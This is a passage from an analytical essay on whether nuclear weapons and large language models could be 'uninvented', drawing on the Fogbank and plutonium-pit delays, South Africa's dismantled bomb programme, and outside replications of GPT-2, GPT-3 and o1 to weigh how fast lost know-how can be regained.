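The Defense Department had asked for 50 to 80 pits a year by 2030, and Congress passed a law requiring at least 80 in 2030, after 10 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. NNSA has acknowledged that it can't reach 80 by 2030. In 2021 it expected to finish the Savannah River plant between 2032 and 2035, at a cost of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. In its budget request for fiscal year 2025, it raised the cost estimate to between $18 billion and $25 billion. Congress's auditors found in January 2023 that NNSA had no complete schedule or cost estimate for the whole effort, and in August 2025 the deputy energy secretary ordered a review of how NNSA was managing it.

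### How much of the delay was lost skill

| Cause of delay | Fogbank | Pits |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Few records, hardly any experienced staff and an impurity nobody knew about | Los Alamos had to learn to make pits fit for the arsenal; Savannah River has to train a new workforce |
| Missing buildings | The new plant opened about a year late | Rocky Flats is gone and its large replacement is unfinished |
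| Safety rules | A dispute over their meaning, then a late switch to stricter ones | The long halt at Los Alamos after 2013 |
| Budgets | NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant | Congress refused to pay for the Modern Pit Facility |
| Changed plans | Officials closed the old plant before they planned the refurbishment | Officials kept changing how many pits to make and where |

Lost skill explains only part of the thirty-five-year gap between the end of production at Rocky Flats and the pit of October 2024. Los Alamos showed in 2007 that it could make pits for the arsenal. Since then, unfinished buildings, safety problems and changes of plan have probably delayed production more than any gap in knowledge of how to make a pit. Making 80 pits a year rather than ten also requires many more trained people, and experienced staff have to take time away from production to teach them.

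The United States also had little urgent need for new pits. It had thousands of old ones in storage, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some people think it will need few, if any, new ones for decades. A government that badly wanted pits could probably have had them much sooner. The dates therefore suggest how long recovery takes at a peacetime pace, and a disarmament agreement would have to allow for a state that tried to recover faster.

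The causes in the table also overlap. GAO thought that Y-12's lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety rules made the Fogbank delay more likely. Sims would also count the ability to coordinate a construction project as tacit knowledge, so some of the delay that looks like a building problem may have been a loss of skill.

Like the designers' testimony, the evidence from Fogbank and the plutonium pits applies mainly to sophisticated weapons, because both cases involve making exact copies of those weapons' parts. Los Alamos came close to certifying a substitute for Fogbank once the computer models had improved. A state content with a simpler weapon might avoid such materials entirely.

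Within that limit, the Fogbank and pit cases suggest that a country can lose the ability to make something well in one working lifetime, even while the laboratories that designed it stay open, and that a rich state can recover the ability in years. The United States could draw on surviving laboratories, old warheads and people who still worked with similar materials. A state that had shut down its whole weapons complex would have none of these, and it would also have to build new plants, which takes years and is hard to hide. A disarmament agreement that required states to demolish their old plants would therefore slow a return to the bomb and give inspectors a better chance of noticing it.

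## South Africa: a state that gave up its bombs

The United States stopped testing and let some production lines close but kept its arsenal and laboratories, whereas South Africa gave up both. In about twenty years, South Africa built a handful of nuclear weapons, took them apart and closed the workshops that had made them, which is nearly what Sims thought uninvention would require. *Disarmament dividend* (Möser, 2025) describes South Africa as the only country to have developed a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it.

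### Six bombs and about 400 people

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. According to the IAEA's 1993 report, *The Denuclearization of Africa*, South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining. In 1974 the prime minister redirected the work towards a small nuclear deterrent. When the government stopped production in November 1989, it had six complete devices and some parts of a seventh, including the uranium core.

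Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the IAEA, counts five real weapons in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), because one of the six devices was suitable only for an underground demonstration explosion. He notes that all the completed devices were of one simple type.

The physicist David Albright, one of the programme's first historians, reported in 1994 that it had employed about 70 people in the early 1980s and about 230 at the end, only about half of whom worked directly on explosives or weapons. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), which cites Albright's figures, estimates that about 400 people worked directly on the programme over its whole life. These numbers, which leave out the people who enriched the uranium,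 are well below the number who worked on Britain's first bomb.

South Africa's timeline separates weapon design from the production of fissile material more clearly than most countries' timelines do. By mid-1977 the civilian atomic energy board had built a device that lacked only its uranium core. The enrichment plant did not produce enough uranium for a core until the second half of 1979, about two years later.

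In 1979 the government transferred the programme to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, and only a small group of key staff moved with it. Armscor finished a prototype of a deliverable bomb in December 1982 but had no production model that met its requirements until August 1987. The IAEA attributes the delay largely to rigorous safety and security testing. Kelley blames a serious safety defect in the mechanical design, and says the new staff understood manufacturing and reliability but not physics. Both may be right, since engineers find such defects through rigorous testing. The handover suggests that a new organisation can struggle even when it starts with a finished device and a few of the people who made it, though it isn't clear how much of the delay came from breaking up the old team.

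### Taking the programme apart

On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the weapons, melt down the uranium and return it to the civilian nuclear authority. They finished returning it on 6 September 1991, two months after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered staff to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told Parliament that the programme had existed.

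The inspectors who came in April recommended that South Africa go further and destroy the remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal sensitive dimensions. One of their criteria for counting a part as destroyed was that restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. They applied a similar standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests, and workers filled these with sand and reinforced concrete in July 1993. This standard is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninvention, because it leaves nothing worth copying. But it applies to objects and papers, and the inspectors had no equivalent for what the staff remembered.

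Destroying documents makes weapons harder to rebuild, but it also makes it harder to prove that none are left. South Africa partly avoided this problem by destroying most of the classified weapons documents while keeping thousands of operating records from its enrichment plant. Inspectors used these records to estimate how much weapons uranium the plant could have produced. The figures seemed inconsistent at first, but the discrepancy shrank when the inspectors re-examined the records, and they accepted South Africa's declaration as consistent with the plant's capacity. VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a Vienna research centre's summary of a discussion with one of the inspectors, describes the original records as crucial to verification.

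The IAEA reported "no indication" that any sensitive components remained usable. An IAEA speaker later pointed out that the agency had drafted this wording carefully. It is weaker than saying that nothing remained. The arms control analyst Joseph Cirincione (2004) still thought questions would remain until South Africa was completely open about its nuclear complex.

The agency then lost most of its detailed records of the 1993 visits. Kelley recalls that it kept them locked up and shared them with no government, so there were no other copies. Offices moved, people retired, and by 2004 staff could find almost none of the records. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Knowledge of how to verify disarmament can therefore disappear too. Kelley wrote his history partly to save what he remembered.

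### What happened to the staff

Most of the staff stayed on after 1989 to dismantle the weapons and facilities. In 1992 the government handed the weapons plant to Denel, a new state company, which tried to run it commercially. This failed, and the plant closed in 1993. Denel took on some of the remaining staff, and the others lost their jobs.

The University of Pretoria surveyed the programme's former employees and found that many had suffered financially. Those who had resigned usually found other work, and most people who joined another firm earned at least as much as before. Of those laid off, 71 percent were "very dissatisfied". In March 1994 a group of 16 threatened to reveal secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they received better severance terms, and Armscor obtained a court order to stop them.

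Layoffs like these may speed up the loss of skills at home but help those skills spread abroad. Some South African individuals and companies took part in A. Q. Khan's nuclear black market. Kelley adds that in 1993 the former weapons plant was making magnets suited to uranium centrifuges, and that this work may have directly helped Khan's network. Converting a weapons plant to commercial work can therefore preserve skills that a disarmament agreement is meant to let lapse.

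### What a restart would need today

South Africa still has some of its bomb-grade uranium. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, put the amount at about 185 pounds (84 kilograms) in 2015. BusinessTech, relaying an investigation from the same year, reported that the country had enough for half a dozen bombs. Outsiders' estimates vary, and these two are hard to reconcile. Kelley says South Africa declared hundreds of kilograms in 1991, and some of the difference has probably gone into fuel for its research reactor.

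| Part of a restart | Documented | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | The last weapons team broke up in 1993 | Few former staff are still working, and the team would have to be built again |
| Plant | Armscor dismantled its uranium workshop, and the enrichment plant that supplied the weapons stopped in February 1990 | Workshops for a few simple bombs would take less time than a new enrichment plant |
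| Material | Bomb-grade uranium remains under IAEA safeguards | A government could seize it quickly, but inspectors would probably notice soon |

If the government used this uranium, rebuilding the team would probably take longest. Someone who joined the programme at 25 in 1989 would be 62 in 2026, and an engineer who was 30 when the first device was finished would be 77. Civilian nuclear skills may have thinned as well. In the Sunday Times' *Nuclear plans must prioritise local suppliers* (2025), the reactor company Stratek Global says that skilled staff left South Africa after the country suspended its nuclear programme in 2010, though the company was arguing for more local contracts.

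The new team could plausibly build a handful of simple bombs in a few years, though this is a guess. The original team took about six years to go from official approval to a device without its core. A few good physicists could probably design the bombs on paper, as in the Nth Country Experiment, but the team would still have to learn to make and assemble the parts. A diplomatic crisis would begin as soon as inspectors found the uranium missing.

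A government that wanted to delay that alarm, or wanted more bombs than its stock allowed, would have to enrich uranium again. The enrichment plant would probably take the longest. South Africa announced its enrichment project in 1970 and did not have enough enriched uranium for one device until 1979. By keeping the uranium, it avoided repeating the step that took longest the first time.

South Africa is therefore further from uninventing the bomb than its empty workshops suggest. In *Staying the course*, Pretorius (2024) found that South African policymakers understand irreversibility narrowly, as taking the uranium out of military use and putting it under international safeguards. She argues that South Africa would give up the uranium, and its right to enrich more, only if the nuclear-armed states took similar steps.

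South Africa was also an easier case than most, because few people there wanted to keep the bombs. Kelley writes that the armed forces seemed reluctant to embrace weapons unsuited to the war they were fighting, and that the government expected apartheid to end and wanted to leave a clear record. Governments that see nuclear weapons as the basis of their security would find it much harder to give them up.

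### Materials, skills, institutions and meanings

*Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* (2023) notes that governments and diplomats have used "irreversibility" in different, sometimes conflicting ways. Ritchie treats it as a matter of degree. At the low end of his scale, a state has dismantled its weapons but kept the parts and factories. Further along, it has given up every means of producing weapons. He extends the scale to include limits on civilian nuclear power, because a state with reactors and fuel plants could rebuild its weapons more easily. Few governments would accept such limits, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

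Ritchie accepts that no arrangement can guarantee irreversibility. A state determined to rebuild at any cost could probably do so. Disarmament can only make this harder and less attractive, and he identifies four things that a state has to keep connected in order to have nuclear weapons:

- Materials include uranium and plutonium, but also buildings, tools and missiles.
- Skills include the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasised.
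- Institutions are the organisations and routines that bring people together, pay them and give them work.
- Meanings are the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary, legitimate or prestigious.

If a government only cuts the connections between the parts of a weapons programme, each part can lie dormant until a later government reconnects it. Ritchie, borrowing a distinction from the scholar Zahar Koretsky, calls this weak decline. In strong decline, the parts themselves are gone: the plants no longer exist, the specialists have died and nobody can easily imagine wanting the weapons back.

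South Africa falls somewhere between the two. It broke up the institutions, and most of the skills were lost with them. Its attitude to the weapons also changed, and in 1995 it played a leading role in making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The main part of the old programme that remains is the uranium.

Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s, where all four weakened together. The end of the Cold War made the weapons seem less important, so senior officials lost interest in them. Military officers saw less future in nuclear careers, laboratories lost experienced people, and Rocky Flats closed. Each change reinforced the others. But the government still wanted its arsenal, and it halted much of the decline by spending heavily on stockpile stewardship. The example therefore supports Ritchie's account of how a weapons complex can decline more than it supports his conclusion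 that irreversible disarmament is "possible, perhaps even likely" once the process begins.

Ritchie admits that his analysis is speculative, because no established nuclear power has disarmed. His framework doesn't show how much time each of the four factors would add to rearmament. The South African case suggests that a stock of nuclear material could matter more than the other three to a state that wanted only a few crude bombs.

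He adds that dismantling a weapons complex takes new institutions. After the Soviet collapse, the United States set up programmes to secure or destroy weapons in the former Soviet states, alongside the projects that kept scientists at home. The threat by the 16 South Africans shows why such help may be worth the money.

### Could the ability to rebuild keep the peace?

The American journalist Jonathan Schell saw the survival of nuclear knowledge as a reason to think that abolition could work. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that states give up their nuclear weapons but keep an agreed ability to make them again. A state would gain little by cheating, because it would know that its rivals could soon rearm and retaliate. Schell would also have let states keep defences strong enough to blunt an attack by a cheater that had hidden or built a few bombs. Deterrence would continue, but retaliation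 would come weeks after an attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of deterrence, thought such a world would be dangerous. In a 2009 essay, *A World without Nuclear Weapons?*, he imagined a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and strike each other's nuclear facilities first. Every serious crisis could start a race to rearm, because the first state to finish could threaten or attack the rest. Schelling doubted that this would be safer than a world in which some states kept weapons that could survive an attack.

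Schell and Schelling mostly disagree about how governments would behave if they could rebuild nuclear weapons quickly. Schell expected them to hold back because a race would gain them nothing, while Schelling expected them to hurry because they could not be sure their rivals were holding back. Fear and restraint would both matter little if rebuilding took many years, so the decay of skill is important to both arguments.

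Ritchie doubts that a disarmed state could stay ready to rearm for long, and points to American plans for resuming nuclear tests. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to remain able to test within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists. Even so, a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the United States would struggle to meet that deadline. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official, thought testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

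This is a problem for Schell, because even a rich country with working laboratories could not keep one part of its nuclear skill fully ready. Schell could reply that the United States had little reason to try harder, because it still had thousands of weapons. A state whose safety depended on rebuilding quickly would spend more and practise more often. But more convincing preparations would also alarm its neighbours more, as Schelling feared.

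### When one rival forgets faster

The friction that MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped for would slow everyone down, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose one state secretly starts to rebuild. Let *C* be the time it needs, *H* the time an honest rival needs, and *D* the time before the rival notices and starts its own effort. If the rival notices before the cheater has finished, the cheater will be the only one with bombs for

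*D* + *H* − *C*.

If the result is negative, the honest state finishes first. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the rival notices after two months.

| | Cheater needs | Honest rival needs | Warning before the first bomb | Cheater's monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ready to rebuild | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Equal decay | 60 months | 60 months | 58 months | 2 months |
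| Unequal decay | 24 months | 60 months | 22 months | 38 months |

If know-how decays equally in every country, a cheater's monopoly still lasts two months, but other countries have almost five years to respond before the first bomb is ready. That should ease Schelling's worry, since most crises end sooner. Equal decay weakens the quick retaliation Schell wanted, but a cheater would still gain only a short lead.

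Unequal decay is worse on both accounts. The cheater would have more than three years to threaten its rival or destroy the plants the rival needed, so the rival's ability to rebuild would be a poor deterrent. The slower state might also decide it could not win a race, and so attack its rival's facilities at the first sign of trouble. There would still be almost two years of warning, which might be enough if other countries acted together.

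Skill would probably fade unevenly even if nobody cheated. A state with nuclear submarines or a large civilian industry would keep more of it. A country whose old weapons were simple would have less to relearn than one that depended on complex warheads. Stored uranium would let a state start making bombs without first building an enrichment plant.

Negotiators could let every state keep a declared team of weapons specialists under inspection, much as Schell wanted to preserve an agreed readiness to rearm. That would narrow the differences in how quickly rivals could rearm, but it would also let them all do so sooner. Closing the weapons laboratories and removing the fissile material would slow rearmament, though states with civilian nuclear industries would still have a head start. Inspectors would also struggle to compare how much weapons knowledge each state's engineers had lost.

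## GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1: language models rebuilt from what was published

No country or company has given up AI development and later tried to return to it, so AI has no equivalent of the Fogbank story. But outsiders have several times tried to match a language model without its makers' help, much as the Soviet and British programmes tried to re-create a bomb that others had already built. Three models from the American company OpenAI make useful test cases, because the company revealed less about each one than about the one before. In 2019 it published a paper on GPT-2 and released smaller versions of the model. In 2020 it described GPT-3 at length but did not release the weights. In 2024 it demonstrated o1 and disclosed very little about how it had trained the model.

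Other teams produced models comparable to GPT-2 after about six months, GPT-3 after about seven and o1 after about four. The Soviet and British bombs took four and five years. Much of that gap exists because making a bomb requires building factories, not just writing software. Several of the AI teams also had advantages that a long halt would remove.

### GPT-2 for less than $50

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which has 1.5 billion weights, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a version they had trained themselves at Brown University. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to replicate. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, Gokaslan and Cohen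 were 23 and 24, and wanted to show that such work did not require an elite laboratory with plenty of money and PhDs. OpenAI released the full model that November.

The two students resemble the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment, except that they produced a working model rather than a design on paper. But published papers did not cover everything such a project needed. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt from the same year, describes the documentation for Google's AI chips as confusing and often out of date. Its author solved many undocumented problems by trial and error.

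Since then, the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen sharply. The best record of this decline comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who publishes his training code and invites others to improve it.

| Date | What was trained | Hardware | Hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original GPT-2 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 | $43,000 |
| May 2024 | The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights | 8 Nvidia A100 chips | 1.5 | $20 |
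| July 2024 | Full-size GPT-2 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | A model slightly better than GPT-2 | 8 H100s | 12 | $290 |
| January 2026 | A model slightly better than GPT-2 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 |
| March 2026 | A model slightly better than GPT-2 | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $48 |

The 2024 figures come from Willison (2024) and from Morales, in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Willison (2025) reported the 12-hour run, and its cost is calculated from a rental price of $24 an hour. Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's January result. The last row comes from the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), which he has kept updating. *Train your own ChatGPT*, a blog post by the software vendor Apidog, gives a later record of 1.65 hours.

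Cheaper chips explain most of the first part of this fall, from 2019 to 2024. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* divides it into three factors: hardware became about ten times cheaper for the same arithmetic, Karpathy needed about a third as many operations, and better use of the chips accounts for the remaining factor of about two. These estimates are rough, and better use of the chips may have contributed almost nothing.

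Chips account for almost none of the second part of the fall in cost. Between July 2024 and March 2026 the cost fell fourteenfold on the same type of machine, whose rental price barely changed. The gain came from better methods and data, and anyone can read how it was done. Changing the training text alone cut the record training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

Like the PCR machine, the code also black-boxes many decisions that once took experience. The user of *nanochat* picks one number, the depth of the model, and the program calculates the other settings.

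Karpathy's results are good evidence of what rebuilding GPT-2 costs, but weaker evidence that people without ties to OpenAI could do it. He worked at OpenAI twice, though not when it made GPT-2, and he thanks Alec Radford, GPT-2's lead author, for advice. He also had the original model to compare against. GPT-2 is now a very weak model, and he compares talking to his version with talking to a kindergartener. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working together, which creates difficulties that don't arise on a single rented machine.

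### Who matched GPT-3

GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, with 175 billion weights. The paper that announced it in May 2020 gave the model's structure, the sources of its text and the main training settings. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies he finished in late 2022.

Google's British laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. An inspector relying on public announcements would have learned a year late that a second company had reached GPT-3's level.

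Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but were held back because they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improved as they grew. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than anything else did. News of Hiroshima had a similar effect on the Soviet bomb programme, and no halt would erase the knowledge that such a thing can be built. Cottier guesses that without the published papers, somebody else would have made the discovery about six months later, with a range of one to eighteen months.

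He found only two teams that explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, got as far as a model with 20 billion weights. Meta succeeded, by his reckoning, with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, though he estimates that the project itself took 78 days. He also estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on computing, including trial and error, compared with OpenAI's $49 million, and had a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Meta had newer chips that were up to six times as efficient, and could use tools for training large models that other groups had published.

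Access to computing power was the largest obstacle for most imitators. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier ranks expertise second, meaning the ability to overcome the difficulties of training a large model. Data and ideas mattered less because the data was cheap and most of the ideas were public.

Cottier also tried to estimate how far money can replace skill. A team with about $2 million for computing could afford few failed attempts, so he thought it would have needed people and hardware available only to the top three to seven laboratories. A team with about $10 million could afford more failures, and he thought roughly four people with two years' combined full-time experience of training models with at least a billion weights would have been enough. These are one researcher's guesses, with wide margins of error, but they fit the history of the bomb programmes, which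 spent more to make up for missing skill. They also suggest that some skill was still necessary, since even the richer team needed somebody who had done similar work before.

In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code in advance, EleutherAI would have finished its model about two months sooner and Meta about two weeks sooner. Meta needed the code less because it had more people with more experience. After a long halt, every team would be more like EleutherAI, or worse off, so archived instructions such as training code would help them more.

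It is debatable whether Meta matched GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reported that OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks and worse on three, with erratic results on some others. People who used both models often found OPT much worse in practice, and Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. The comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI had kept improving the GPT-3 that customers used. If the critics are right, a strong team with a published recipe came closer to reproducing GPT-3's test scores than its ability in practice.

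### What the GPT-3 paper left out

Unusually, Meta published the notes its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the aim was to let other researchers build on the work. The 114-page logbook shows how much happens between the settings in a paper and a finished model.

The first problem was hardware failure. Meta trained the model on 992 chips over about two months. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 times when engineers had to stop training, run diagnostic tests, remove the faulty machines and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. They estimate at least 70 more automatic restarts. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculates from the logs that the job was running for only 52 to 59 percent of the period.

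The second was instability. Training should gradually reduce the model's prediction error, but the error sometimes shot up and stayed high. The engineers found they could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. They had to judge which checkpoint to use. They noticed that failures tended to coincide with two warning signs in the model's internal numbers, so they picked checkpoints where those numbers looked healthy.

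They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting one of the warning numbers fixed some of the failures but not others. The published graph of the learning rate, which would be a smooth line in a textbook, has a series of steps where somebody intervened.

Before the run, the team left out parts of a well-known text collection because they seemed to make smaller test models unstable. pushpendre's *Lessons from OPT logbook* notes that the engineers also chose an older, simpler component because they could not get the standard one to work reliably with their low-precision arithmetic. The topics of an engineering conference talk on the project, listed by @Scale, included the limits of small experiments as a guide to a large run. When a team cannot trust its small experiments, it has to learn some lessons during the expensive large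 run.

OpenAI's engineers may have had quite different problems, since they used different chips and software. But a reader could not have learned from the GPT-3 paper what to do when the error started rising during training. Most of that knowledge is relational tacit knowledge, which the engineers could put into words if they made the effort. A smaller part is more like the laser builders' know-how, because Meta's team could report that a lower learning rate helped, and which signs went with trouble, but had no full explanation for either.

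### How soon DeepSeek matched o1

Unlike earlier chatbots, which began their answer at once, OpenAI's o1 first writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try several approaches and correct mistakes. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers, and that the results improved with more training and with more time spent on each question. It did not publish the procedure, and users saw only a summary of the reasoning. Competitors therefore knew that the method worked and roughly what it was, but they had no detailed plans like those Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union.

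The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full version. The company reported in its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1. o1 scored higher on some other tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek chose the tests, but it also released R1's weights, so anyone could check the model's scores.

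DeepSeek then explained the method that OpenAI had kept secret. It gave an ordinary language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could verify. The model wrote a batch of attempts at each problem, and training made the attempts that scored above the batch's average more likely. This alone raised the score on the mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. The resulting model's writing mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the final version in several stages, beginning with a few thousand examples of clear reasoning.

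DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed: rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through a tree of possible continuations, as chess programs do. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on something like these. Researchers rarely publish their dead ends, and a newcomer who doesn't know about them can waste months repeating them.

Even this account was incomplete, and DeepSeek released neither its training data nor its training code. For *DAPO* (2025), Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the published method on a smaller model and scored 30 on the competition where DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same starting model. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. They worked out several fixes of their own, reached 50, and published the code and data in March 2025. A skilled team had thus closed the gap in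 the written record within two months. In September 2025 *Nature* published a longer, peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, which said more about the data and reported that the reasoning stage cost $294,000, on top of several million dollars for the underlying model.

R1 probably built on work that DeepSeek had begun before o1 appeared. DeepSeek had published the core of its reinforcement learning method in February 2024, seven months before anybody outside OpenAI saw o1. The two companies read the same literature and were approaching the same result, so the four months between o1 and R1 measure how far behind DeepSeek was, not how long the work took.

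### How the craft gets written down

The lessons the OPT engineers learned by being woken at night are now much easier to find. *Resources* (2024), a list for machine learning engineers, collects the public logbooks of OPT, BLOOM and other models and recommends them as some of the best sources on unstable training. Engineers have also built much of this know-how into software. In 2024, Meta trained a much larger model, Llama 3, on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days, the training had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and automatic systems handled nearly all of them.

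Recent guides give more detail. *The Smol Training Playbook*, which the AI company Hugging Face published in October 2025, is a book-length account of training a model with three billion weights. About a tenth of the way through the run, the team found that the model was doing worse than an older, smaller one had at the same stage. They traced the problem to a programming error that gave different chips the same random starting numbers, fixed it and restarted the run. The error had caused no crash or obvious warning, but future teams can now read how to recognize the problem and where to look for its cause.

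The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training text, its code and checkpoints from throughout the process. Someone rebuilding the model could compare their own run with the original at each stage and see where the two diverged, whereas the British and Soviet bomb designers had nothing comparable to check their work against.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Each record holder must publish the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, values the contest partly because its history shows roughly how much effort each improvement took; AI agents had contributed four of the recent entries. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* warns that some of the tricks work only on models that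 small, and the contest's founder agrees.

The guides still assume background knowledge. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), the slides for a course given that August, offers "do-this-not-that" advice from runs on the laboratory's supercomputers, including how to save checkpoints and recover from failures. The course is for people who may never have trained a large language model but who already know how to use a supercomputer and have attended that day's earlier lectures. They also have the instructors in the room. After a long halt, the slides would still be in the archive, but readers with the background needed to use them would be hard to find.

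Frontier companies publish much less than this. The best-documented models are smaller and weaker than the leading ones, and what a company learned from its largest training run mostly stays with the people who worked on it.

### Signs that unwritten skill still matters

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models, whose weights can be downloaded, were about a year behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 it put the lag at about four months. If secrets and experience gave companies a lasting advantage, outsiders should have been falling further behind.

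A lag of four months suggests that a capable rival can work around any company's secrets fairly soon. The figure probably understates the true gap, because closed companies use their newest models internally before releasing them and open developers can tune their models for public tests. It also measures only how quickly active, experienced teams catch up with each other.

The pay offered to experienced AI researchers, however, suggests that papers and code leave out something important. In mid-2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Part of that may be for secrets the researcher could simply tell a new employer. And a company spending some $70 billion a year, largely on chips and data centres, would gain $700 million from someone who helped it use them one percent better. Such offers show that experience is valuable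 at the frontier, but not that it would take long to regain.

Meta had matched GPT-3's scores, kept the most detailed public logbook in the field and owned more chips than almost anyone. Yet developers found its Llama 4 models disappointing when they came out in April 2025, and the company postponed the largest of them. Money, chips and good notes had not been enough to keep Meta level with the leaders, though poor management may have been a large part of the trouble, as in Iraq. Meta then spent heavily on new staff, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which brought it back to within a few months of the leaders. That recovery took a year, far less time than anything in the nuclear cases, but Meta could hire people who had just been training frontier models elsewhere.

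### Why the copies may make a restart look too easy

The teams that copied these models had several advantages besides the written record. One was that chips kept getting cheaper, so the teams could afford more failed attempts. A halt might stop chip prices from falling further, but it would not reverse the declines that had already happened.

People also changed employers and took their skill with them. Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, had worked at OpenAI on a system that learned to play a video game. She had not worked on GPT-3, but she had seen how the company ran large training jobs. Laser-building skill had also spread partly this way. AI staff often move between rival companies, so hardly any of these cases shows what a team could do with documents alone.

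A team can also learn from a rival's finished model by training its own model on the rival's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models. Distillation is less likely to explain R1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning. But unlike the makers of GPT-3, any team working since 2023 has had good models to question, to compare with its own and to generate examples.

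A more basic difficulty is that nobody has stopped training language models. All these copies date from a period when the number of people doing so grew every year. They could hire from one another, ask questions in public forums and use tools that others maintained. Partway through its run, the OPT team installed a new version of Nvidia's training software, which eased one of the instabilities. After twenty years without large training runs, nobody would be releasing such updates.

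These cases test the first premise of the uninvention argument, that written knowledge is not enough. They suggest that written knowledge gets builders much closer to a working language model than it did to a working bomb, and that skilled people can fill the gaps in months. They can't show whether the skill decays, because AI development has never truly paused.

### The lean years after 1969

Language models are neural networks, a type of program loosely inspired by the brain, and neural networks have gone out of fashion before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built early versions called perceptrons, which attracted funding and extravagant press coverage. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book proving that the simplest networks could not learn certain easy tasks. By the usual account, the proof halted research in the field until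 the mid-1980s.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), and found that the story of a proof ending neural network research was too simple. Researchers already knew the limits of simple networks. They hoped to overcome them with several layers of adjustable weights, but had no good way to train such networks. Funding moved to rival approaches to AI, and the book *Perceptrons* helped justify the shift. A few people still kept working on neural networks, some of them in psychology, neuroscience or signal processing, where the dispute mattered less. The simpler story took hold afterwards, and people on both sides found it useful.

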